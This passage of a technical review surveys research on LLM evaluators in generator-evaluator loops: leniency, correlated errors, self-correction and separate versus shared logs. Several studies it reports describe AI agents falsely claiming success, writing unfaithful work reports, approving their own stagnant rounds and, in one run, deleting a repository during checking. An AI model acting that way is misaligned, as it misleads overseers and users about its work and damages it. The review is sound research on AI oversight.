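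Keeping separate logs for the generator and evaluator cannot remove this kind of preference. In the reanalysis and the unlabelled story test, evaluators saw only the material to compare, not the conversation that produced it, so any preference they showed would also appear in a fresh session.

### A general readiness to approve

Evaluators are also too generous towards work they had no part in. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge about 1,300 trajectories of agents that shopped online, used web forums or operated desktop programs. The evaluators read the task, the screenshots and the actions, but none of the text the agents had written, and many belonged to a different model family from the agent. They still approved a large share of the failures, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, recognised 94%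 of the successful trajectories but only 55% of the failed ones.

The usual ways to improve a verdict barely helped. On VisualWebArena, the benchmark with the shopping tasks, an evaluator that reasoned step by step flagged 47% of failures. Taking the majority of several verdicts raised this to 48%. A majority vote removes random mistakes, but a single verdict on a failed trajectory was correct only about half the time, so the majority was often wrong too. Restricting the evaluator to two labels, success and failure, lowered the share of failures it flagged to 36%. Andrade and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because models learn from human ratings and may come to confuse what is true with what raters like, but their experiments don't test this.

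In their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, the model first receives the task and a little context, such as the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt would look like. It then reads the full trajectory alongside this description and gives a verdict. Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, and the agent buys the first search result. An ordinary evaluator tends to accept this, but one that has already written that the agent should sort the results by price, or at least compare them, has a specific reason to object.

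| Evaluator | Failures flagged, before → after | Successes recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% |

Failure detection rose by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14, both with GPT-4.1 Mini. If 70% of candidates were correct, as in the example at the start of this section, a candidate approved by GPT-4.1 Mini would have a 79% chance of being correct before the change and an 86% chance after it. GPT-5 gained less because it was less lenient to begin with, so newer models may gain even less.

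The stricter evaluator recognises fewer successes partly because the benchmark's scripts check only certain results. An agent that buys the first item without comparing prices passes the benchmark if that item happens to be the cheapest. The evaluator rejects such a run, and a careful person might too.

Better verdicts also improved the agents' work. Andrade and colleagues ran a Reflexion-style loop on VisualWebArena. Verdicts from the benchmark's scripts raised the success rate by up to 21 points over three rounds of retries. Self-Grounded Verification raised it by up to 10.4 points, while the ordinary evaluator produced almost no improvement. In a second test, the evaluator commented while the agent was still working. The success rate was 45% without an evaluator, 46% with the ordinary one and 54% with Self-Grounded Verification. A lenient evaluator therefore adds little to a loop, even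 if it reliably approves good work, because it gives no criticism when the agent needs it.

Separate logs do not remove agreement bias, since these evaluators showed it without ever seeing the agents' reasoning. The remedy still needs some separation, because the evaluator has to state its expectations before it reads the attempt. A program with a shared log would have to leave the log out of that model call. It also matters who writes the expectations, and in buddyMe that is largely the generator.

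### Blind spots that both roles share

In the earlier example, the generator mistakenly used 6 as Python's number for Saturday. A fresh evaluator has a reasonable chance of noticing this if it was a slip in one reply. But if the model has learned the wrong numbering, a new session will start with the same error, whatever its log contains.

Different models also make such correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some of this agreement may come from misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. After adjusting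 for accuracy, a shared developer added only about two percentage points to the agreement. In a second set of 349 models, a shared developer added almost seven points and a shared architecture almost eight.

They then used the best model from each company as the answer key for all the others. This scored weaker models too high, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the key contained the same mistake, and stronger models too low, because they got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong. The inflation was often greatest for models from the same company as the key. A second model therefore helps as an evaluator only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and there may be fewer such differences as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between LLMs and another type of judging system, and more expensive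 versions from the same vendors did not remove them.

An evaluator's own ability to do the task matters too. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), models judged other models' answers markedly better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. This may be partly because some questions are easier both to answer and to judge. Even so, a model that evaluates its own work will probably be worse at judging the answers it got wrong, which are the ones that most need a good evaluator.

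Repeating the evaluation doesn't solve the problem. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) defines error coupling as the probability that the evaluator accepts a candidate when it is wrong, which is 1 − c in the formula above. With the evaluator that catches 30% of wrong candidates, a passed candidate is right 75% of the time. If a second evaluation made its mistakes independently, a candidate that passed both would be right 79% of the time. If the second evaluation passes exactly the same candidates as the first, the figure stays at 75%, however many times the program repeats it, and a developer who treats each approval as new evidence would become more confident for no reason. According to the paper, a fresh session of the same model weakens the coupling because the reasoning that led to the mistake is gone. This is plausible for slips, but the argument is theoretical, and only review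 experiments with injected errors can show how much a fresh session helps.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured agreement between the two roles directly. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, and then asked the same model whether the result had it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to answer the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid. They call the rate of agreement generator-evaluator self-consistency, and adjust it for chance:

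adjusted consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The average was 0.89 for valid examples but only 0.40 for "none of the above", so a model can write a question correctly and then fail to answer it. These averages cover 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

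More consistent models can be less safe to use in a loop. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested models against a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Among models with equal scores on a medical exam benchmark, the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to complete consistency roughly triples the odds of a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma because a developer wants the generator and evaluator to apply the same standards, but a model that does so may also apply the same wrong ones in both roles.

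The result is only suggestive. It rests on differences between ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. Much of the association came from one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges its own explanation. That resembles a common failure in the medical collection, where a model gives broadly sound advice but omits a warning or a follow-up step. A tendency to approve could also produce part of the pattern, because an evaluator that says yes to everything agrees with the generator on many of these tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from consistency.

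Keeping separate logs doesn't change beliefs that the generator and evaluator share, so it may also do little against hallucinations common to several models. Giving the evaluator new information can help with these errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared evaluators that read only a system's output with evaluators that also read the material needed to check it. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims to check against source documents, the best evaluator without the sources reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, not far above guessing, while the worst evaluator with the sources reached 0.775.

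## How many errors a reviewer finds with and without the generator's log

Most of the experiments on leniency asked models for a rating or a verdict. Feedback in a loop also has to name the errors, so a developer needs to know how many errors an evaluator finds with and without the generator's log, and how many of its complaints are false alarms. Few studies have counted these, and the conclusion of the most direct one has since had to be narrowed.

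### Cross-Context Review

For *Cross-Context Review*, first published in March 2026, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each of the 30 pieces, 150 in all: one factual error, one contradiction, one problem that would appear in real use, one passage that readers could misunderstand and one omission. For example, a tutorial on logins signed two kinds of token with the same secret key, and a script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

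The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each, for a total of 360 reviews.

| Condition | What the evaluator reads | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | the conversation that produced the candidate | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
| Same session, second review | the conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |
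| Fresh session with request | the user's request and the candidate | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Fresh session | the candidate only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |

Song computed F1 for each review and then averaged, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.

The first version of the paper tested only run 1, where the fresh session with only the candidate beat all three alternatives. It also wrongly stated that the ranking held in every run. The corrected version averages over the runs, and there this condition is clearly ahead only of the second review in the same session (p = 0.004, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two conditions were equally good). Its lead of 1.5 points over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

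The correction depends partly on the exclusion of one run, the third of the same-session review. The session that managed the experiment had copied all the reviews into structured files, and no raw model output survives. Song found 92% of the excluded run's complaints word for word in the script that had written the files, and so could not confirm that they were unedited model output. That run had an F1 of only 19.4%, and including it would give the fresh session a statistically significant lead over all three alternatives. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified.

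Even the surviving result may not be due to the log. The prompt for the second review steered the model towards new objections, and the score appears to count only the second list, so a model that complied would get no credit for errors it had already reported. A fairer test would count both lists together, and Song published figures for such a test in October 2026. In run 1, two reviews in the same session found 53 of the 150 errors between them (35%), and two reviews in fresh sessions found 64 (43%). But run 1 was the best run for fresh sessions. Depending on which runs are paired, two fresh reviews found between 30% and 43% of the errors, a range that includes the same-session figure.

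Results varied widely between runs. With the same model, candidates and instruction, the fresh evaluator found 56 errors in the first run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third. Its best and worst runs were 13.5 F1 points apart, about twice the largest gap between conditions.

### How the scoring affects the result

A program decided which complaints matched which planted errors. As Song set out in the October paper, it gave each possible match a score:

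score = location + 4 × (share of the error's keywords that appear in the complaint) + type

Location is worth 3 points if the complaint names the error's line and 1 point if it names a line within five lines of it. Type is worth 1 point if the evaluator chose the right one of the five error types. A total of at least 2 counts as a match. An evaluator that objects to a variable name on the line containing the Saturday bug gets credit for finding the bug, because the complaint scores 3 for location. Another evaluator explains the bug correctly but gives no line number and uses only a fifth of the keywords. It gets no credit, because it scores 0.8 for keywords and 1 for type, a total of 1.8. A complaint about a real mistake that nobody planted counts as a false alarm.

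The keywords were in Korean, so the rule may also have given English reviews too little credit. In a follow-up, Song changed the matching to allow for Korean word endings, and the F1 of a single fresh review was then 37.6% instead of 28.6%. Song attributes the rise to the scoring, because rescoring the original reviews gave similar values. The rise is larger than any difference between the four conditions. The low recall in the table is therefore weak evidence that Claude misses three errors in four.

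A more basic problem for studying the generator's log is that the errors were added after the candidates were written, so the conversation contained no reasoning that led to them. Song's same-session evaluator therefore saw nothing like the false claim about Saturday in the earlier example, which could either mislead an evaluator or reveal the mistake.

The fresh-session review found more of the critical errors, 40% compared with 32% for the single same-session review. But there were only 30 critical errors, so the difference is two or three per run, and the same-session review found more of the major and minor errors.

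### Which errors the evaluators found

The log doesn't seem to change which errors Claude notices. In the October paper, Song measured the overlap between pairs of reviews as the number of errors found in both divided by the number found in either. The overlap was 52% between two fresh Claude reviews and 60% between a fresh review and a same-session review. It was lower when the second evaluator was another model, at 46% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though some of that difference could reflect how many errors each model finds.

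In run 1, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better evaluator rather than from using two different models. On the 29 candidates where the calls succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On the tutorials, every condition with another company's model scored above every condition with Claude, but on code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1.

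Adding reviews also adds false alarms. In the follow-up, two independent fresh reviews raised recall from 53% to 62% but cut precision from 30% to 17%. Keeping only errors found in at least two of three fresh reviews worked better, with an F1 of 39.3%, compared with 37.6% for a single review. False alarms can cancel the benefit of a high detection rate. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review detected more errors than any other condition but also rejected 35% of correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly.

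Song also had fresh sessions review the paper itself. The first found 15 errors, including two critical mismatches between the abstract and the tables. A later session, told to focus on the references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of 15 entries, which the earlier review had missed. Song reports no same-session comparison, but these results suggest that a fresh session may miss a whole class of errors until someone asks about them.

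### Why the user's request did not help

In Song's experiment, the evaluator had a lower F1 when it was given the request (23.8%) than when it had to guess the requirements (28.6%), even though knowing them should help. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.057), and in run 3 the evaluator with the request scored higher.

Song suggests that even a plain statement of what the user wanted may anchor the evaluator. The later paper proposes that an evaluator with a list of requirements checks the candidate against the list and pays less attention to whether it is correct and consistent. A reader could notice most of the planted errors, such as wrong facts or contradictions, without the request, so the request had little chance to help in this test. Even for omissions, which the request should make easier to notice, the evaluator found only 13% with the request, against 19% without it.

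The conditions may have differed in the language of the reviews, as well as in the mention of an AI author in one of the prompts, but Song's two papers give different accounts of the language. According to the corrected *Cross-Context Review*, the reviews in both fresh conditions were in English. According to the October paper, 20 of the 30 candidate-only reviews in run 1 were in English, and the reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. If the second account is right, the scoring may have worked against the candidate-only condition, and the request could have done more harm than the table shows. Song also has no record of the prompts the Claude sessions actually received.

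The October experiment repeated the comparison with three other models.

| Evaluator | F1 with the request | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

Song did not test these differences for significance, and most of the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash disappears if failed calls count as reviews that found no errors. So the request helped none of the four models noticeably, and may have hurt some of them slightly. We wouldn't conclude that developers should hide the request from the reviewer, because Song planted few errors that only the request could reveal. In a real loop, a candidate can be correct and consistent and still do something the user didn't ask for.

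### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

The idea that models can't review themselves goes back largely to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer, and then asked the question again with the review in the prompt. They never told the model whether its answer was right. The table shows some of the results on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

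| Model and test | First answer correct | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Reviewing made the answers worse because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier papers that reported gains, including Reflexion in its test on Wikipedia questions, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on the maths problems and 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions, because revision stopped once the model had the right answer.

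They also objected to comparing the accuracy of several model calls with that of one. After two rounds of debate between three copies of GPT-3.5, nine responses in all, accuracy on the maths problems was 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

These results provide little evidence about shared and separate logs, because in every review in the table the model reviewed its own previous answer, never in a fresh session. The wording of the review request also affected scores considerably. After one review, Llama-2 scored from 43.5% to 58.0% on the maths problems, depending on which of three wordings it received.

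Tsui's results suggest that reasoning models are better than other models at catching a slip while they write, but judging a finished argument is harder. Training usually rewards a reasoning model for a correct final answer, which it can reach through faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. When the paper's own generator wrote a proof and judged it in the same reply, it tended to claim success where a separate verifier easily found faults. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and the verifier had also had special training, so the separate call was not the only difference.

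Their remedy was to train the generator to judge itself. For a reply in the required format, the reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the predicted score × quality of the self-analysis)

where every term lies between 0 and 1. A generator that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it calls the proof worthless and explains the faults correctly, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-analysis gets 1.

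After this training, self-review helped. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), proofs improved substantially as the model got more chances to revise them, up to seven, using only its own analysis. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, although these scores come from the project's own verifier. The model wrote its self-analysis in the same reply as the proof, so all its earlier reasoning was still in its context. At least for mathematical proofs, training can offset some of the harm of a shared log.

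### Proofs checked in a separate call

Mathematical systems still tend to check proofs in separate calls. An early example is a pipeline Huang and Yang built in 2025 around Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO, far more than the same models could without it.

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues also went back to separate checks. One model wrote 64 proofs of a problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The method solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score that year was 90.

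Repeating a weak check can make it more reliable at catching flaws. If each check had a 10% chance of catching a flaw, and the checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only 0.1% of the time. But checks by one model tend to miss the same flaws, so the real figure must be higher. Repetition also increases false alarms. If a verifier wrongly reported a fault in 2% of its checks, only 27% of correct proofs would pass all 64. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second evaluator, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults the verifier reported were real. When the meta-verifier's scores were part of the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

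Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a research agent with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on the same Gemini model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that the model recognised flaws it had first overlooked once they separated its final output from its reasoning and added suitable instructions. They suggest that training may encourage the model to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may misleadingly support a wrong conclusion. The second explanation is a direct argument for keeping the generator's log from the evaluator, but they did not test the two explanations against each other.

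On 30 olympiad-level problems, without tools, Aletheia scored 93%. It beat Deep Think, a system that uses the same base model and explores several ideas in parallel, at every amount of computation tested. This is good evidence for the whole design, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separating the reviewer from the generator, because Aletheia also has a reviser and different instructions.

A second comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only problems that Aletheia had already solved. Deep Think solved only 8 of these 13 problems, with about twice the computation, but the 13 were Aletheia's only successes in 700 attempts. If the two systems were equally good and their successes depended partly on luck, Deep Think would still do worse on problems chosen this way.

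The 700 problems, which were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a database, also show how much a separate verifier can miss. Aletheia returned solutions to 212 of them and nothing for the other 488. Mathematicians could mark 200 of the solutions as right or wrong, and 137 of those were fundamentally flawed. Even if Aletheia had no correct solution to any of the 488 problems, its verifier passed a flawed solution in 137 of 625 failures, or 22%. The share would be higher if the verifier had rejected some correct solutions. Most of the 63 correct solutions missed the point of the question, often because loose wording allowed a trivial answer. The verifier passed these too, and only 13 solutions answered what Erdős had meant to ask.

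That test used a model from November 2025. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia with two newer models on FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Each run returned solutions to the same six problems. A majority of the experts accepted four of the solutions from one run and five from the other.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe the most explicit attempt to keep generator and verifier separate. They found that a model which wrote and checked a proof in one session tended to accept its own arguments, a problem they call context contamination. When they used separate calls to the same model, the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. In the final system, the verifier reads only the problem and the proof. It first compares what the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, then checks the citations and the structure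 of the argument, and finally examines each step. The generator reads its previous proof and the verifier's report.

With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. This is impressive given the early failures, and it didn't depend on using a different model as the verifier. The step-by-step procedure probably helped, and GPT-5.5 may simply be better than the models in the first attempts. But the sample is small. If one accepted proof in ten were wrong, there would still be a 17% chance that all 17 were correct. The count also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. An and colleagues removed several parts of the system to see what each contributed, but they didn't test removing the separation.

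Some newer systems share part of the log and check its entries. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes the agent Danus, in which several workers build a common collection of established facts so that they don't have to prove the same thing twice. An independent verifier reviews each entry. But the verifier is a language model rather than a formal proof checker, so it can accept a false entry, and every worker may then build on it.

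### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a complete loop with one log to the same loop with two. Song's evaluators reviewed each candidate, but no generator revised it afterwards, and work on the mathematical systems changed several parts of the design at once. A search found related work, including buddyMe, but no direct experiment. Wang and colleagues published no test of separate against shared logs for buddyMe. *MemBubble* (2026) compares responses from GPT-6 Sol and three other models with no memory, with the full history and with several memory systems in between. It measures how varied the responses are but does not include an evaluator.

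The missing experiment would run the same generator and evaluator on the same tasks, with the same instructions and round limit, and change only whether they share a log. It would count the errors found, false alarms, API calls, different trajectories the generator tries, and hallucinations left in the final candidate. The generator would have to make the errors itself, so that the shared log contained the reasoning behind them. A third condition could give the evaluator the generator's whole log as another agent's work, to separate the effect of reading the log from the effect of presenting it as the evaluator's own. Song's results varied so much from run to run that three runs of 30 candidates would probably be too few.

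## Evaluators that check outside evidence

Developers who separate the evaluator from the generator often also give the evaluator tools, such as a browser or a way to run code. Separation removes the generator's log from the evaluator's prompt, while a tool can add information that neither module's log contains. A developer who makes both changes at once can easily credit an improvement to the wrong one.

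Suppose the generator submits a program with the report "All 12 tests pass." The report may be true, or the generator may have edited the program after last running the tests. An evaluator that reads only the report can't tell which.

| | Evaluator only reads | Evaluator runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the generator's log | Has to believe or doubt "All 12 tests pass" | Can compare the claim with the result, "11 passed, 1 failed" |
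| Without the generator's log | Has to predict the result from the code | Has the result but not the claim |

For a short function, a careful reader could find the failure by working through the code. That is impossible if the failure depends on something outside the text, such as the version of a library on the server. Let T be everything the evaluator reads. If T is the same whether the tests would pass or fail, then

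P(approve | T, tests pass) = P(approve | T, tests fail)

A stricter instruction or a better model can lower both probabilities but can't make them differ. Running the tests can make them differ, because the results are different in the two cases. In the Verification Transport experiment, the generator had already seen even the hidden steps that evaluators requested as evidence.

Evaluators that only read an agent's record are poor at spotting false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In the domains where only the agent could act, it claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. Five LLM evaluators, each with five kinds of prompt, never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 in detecting these false claims, even with the full task specification. They tended to trust confident closing words.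 A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, so the records contained clues, but the classifier had to learn them from runs whose real outcome was known.

An evaluator that only reruns the generator's own tests can miss faults. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database migration in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all needed the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for tables whose key already covered several columns, the code stopped before creating the indexes. An evaluator that repeated the two tests would have approved the work, and only a new test on such a table would have exposed the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an evaluator is most useful when it reads evidence the generator did not use. Otherwise the two may agree only because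 both rely on the same outdated source.

### With and without the log, when the evaluator has tools

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, come closest to varying log access alone. They gave seven coding models tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. When the agent finished, an evaluator in a fresh session received the task and could run its own checks in the agent's live workspace. The evaluator read either just the agent's changes or both the changes and the whole trajectory, and the agent then revised its work. The table shows the average gain in tasks solved, in percentage points, over agents without added checking.

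| Evaluator reads | Evaluator's checks start from | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | the task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes and trajectory | the task | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Changes | the task and the agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes and trajectory | the task and the agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

When the evaluator read the generator's trajectory, scores rose by about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, they fell by 2.7 points in one comparison and rose by 1.0 in the other. In a third test, with games and other visual work, human raters preferred the results when the evaluator had read only the changes. So when an evaluator can run its own checks, reading the generator's log seems to make little difference on average, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the task. These tests come closest to the missing comparison described above, although the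 evaluator always received the log as another agent's work rather than its own.

The results for individual models ranged from −3.4 to +20.7 points, with only three trials per task. Every evaluator also had access to the workspace, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from outside evidence.

The coding agents could run the same checks as the separate evaluator, but they ran a recognisable check between one edit and the next in only 6.2% to 13.6% of cases. Sending an agent back to check its own finished work changed its score by +0.7 to +6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to +6.2 points on SWE-bench, depending on the instruction. The separate evaluator did better than these instructions on Terminal-Bench and about as well as the best of them on SWE-bench. It was also a different model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which could explain part of the difference.

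Acting to check work can also damage it. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to repeat a test, which removed a script the task required, and the run failed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this risk by denying their separate evaluator permission to change the work.

### Long-running loops that mistake stagnation for progress

For some goals, the agent's workspace contains no evidence of success. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a web service that an autonomous loop operated for about six weeks and 61 rounds. The loop judged its own rounds and accepted any that produced a new way of analysing the situation. It accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

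They replaced this self-evaluation with a separately scheduled process that never reads the agent's conversation. It queries the service's database, the version history of the code, web analytics and a ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. If none of the real-world figures has changed, and there is no other valid evidence such as a published page, the process writes a rejection file. The program makes the agent read that file first in the next round. The agent soon turned from analysis to releasing changes. But Park and Choi had also changed the criterion from new analysis to real results, so the separate process may not have caused the shift.

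They then ran a controlled pilot, published in July 2026. An agent edited a sign-up website, and a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of users would sign up. The calculation used four features: whether the page had a clear button to press, the page's size, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator. Each of three evaluators decided which changes went live, in three runs of six rounds each:

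- the agent itself
- a stronger model in a separate role, which read the agent's summary, all the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts
- a rule that accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose

The second resembles the arrangement with two persistent logs. The third is a proxy for the scheduled process, which the test did not include.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that did not raise sign-ups | Real improvements rejected | Final sign-ups, from 33.3 at the start |
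|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 0% | 76.7 |
| Separate model | 44% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| Sign-up rule | 0%, by definition | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in every round. In one run where it evaluated itself, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other users, an email field and a customer quotation, and sign-ups fell to 91. The separate model was more critical, but it approved a redesigned header and a list of benefits that cut sign-ups by 23. The change looked sensible, and the files contained no information about how these simulated users would respond to a page with more content.

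A second task supports this explanation. The text had to meet five visible requirements, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words. The same separate model made no false approvals, while half of the changes the agent approved in its own work achieved nothing. The separate model was as good as the outside check when the text contained everything needed for the verdict.

These error rates are weak evidence. The separate model accepted only nine changes, so 44% is four changes. Park and Choi chose the simulator's formula, and a different one would give different error rates. They also scored all three evaluators by the sign-up count, the same rule the third evaluator used. Their original definition of a false approval covered only changes with exactly zero effect. By that definition all three evaluators score 0%, because every bad change they accepted reduced sign-ups. Real sign-ups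 are also noisy and slow to arrive, so a rule that requires an immediate rise would reject some good changes.

An outside check can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed the email verification step, the rule counted the extra sign-ups as progress. The separate model rejected the change because it would inflate the count with unverified users, which is a sound objection for a real business.

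### Anthropic's application builder

The Anthropic coding system mentioned earlier, whose modules exchange files and agree on test criteria before each chunk of work, has an evaluator that checks outside evidence. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes the system's first full test, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. A planning module expanded the request into 16 features over ten chunks of work. For each chunk, the generator reviewed its own code before handing it over. The evaluator then used Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, and tested the server and the database. If the work fell below the threshold for any criterion, the chunk failed and the generator received a detailed report.

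Some of the bugs would have been hard to notice without using the program. The rectangle tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging, and left the rest of the area empty. Reordering the frames of an animation produced an error because the server read the word "reorder" as a frame number. That bug had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code, according to Prabaker and Wilson's talk about the same system, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026).

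In early runs the evaluator was too lenient, even with a separate context and a browser. It found real bugs, reasoned that they didn't matter much, and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features. In Rajasekaran's experience, though, making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

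A single agent given the same request took 20 minutes, cost $9, and produced an attractive program whose games did not respond to the keyboard. The full system took six hours, cost $200, over 20 times as much, and produced games that worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into chunks and had the evaluator check the application only after a complete build. A music production program built this way took almost four hours and cost $124.70, of which the three evaluations accounted for $10.39, or about 8%. The evaluations still found important gaps. The first found that the user couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button recorded nothing. But the evaluator helped only on work near the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do, and had become "unnecessary overhead" on tasks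 the model could already do reliably alone. It also couldn't judge the quality of the music, because it couldn't hear.

This case report from Anthropic describes one run of each design. The single agent had no planner, attempted fewer features and used far less computation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from separate logs. The case is better evidence that an evaluator can find bugs by using the program it evaluates.

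### When models can correct themselves without outside evidence

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on self-correction up to May of that year. They found no convincing case, on general tasks, of a model improving its answers with only its own prompted feedback. Self-correction did work when a reliable outside source supplied the feedback, or after training on large sets of corrections. Models had trouble mainly with finding the errors, since they could usually revise well once they had reliable feedback.

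Kamoi and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues before them, objected to papers that used the correct answers during revision. They added that other papers had started from needlessly poor first attempts. For example, Self-Refine gave the generator worse instructions or examples on some tasks than it gave the revising step. Other systems searched the web only when correcting an answer, so any improvement may simply come from the search, which the generator could have used from the start. Running code is a fairer source of feedback, because the generator has to write the code before it can be run.

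They did allow for tasks in which checking is much easier than solving, such as the Game of 24. The player has to reach 24 from four given numbers, and anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic.

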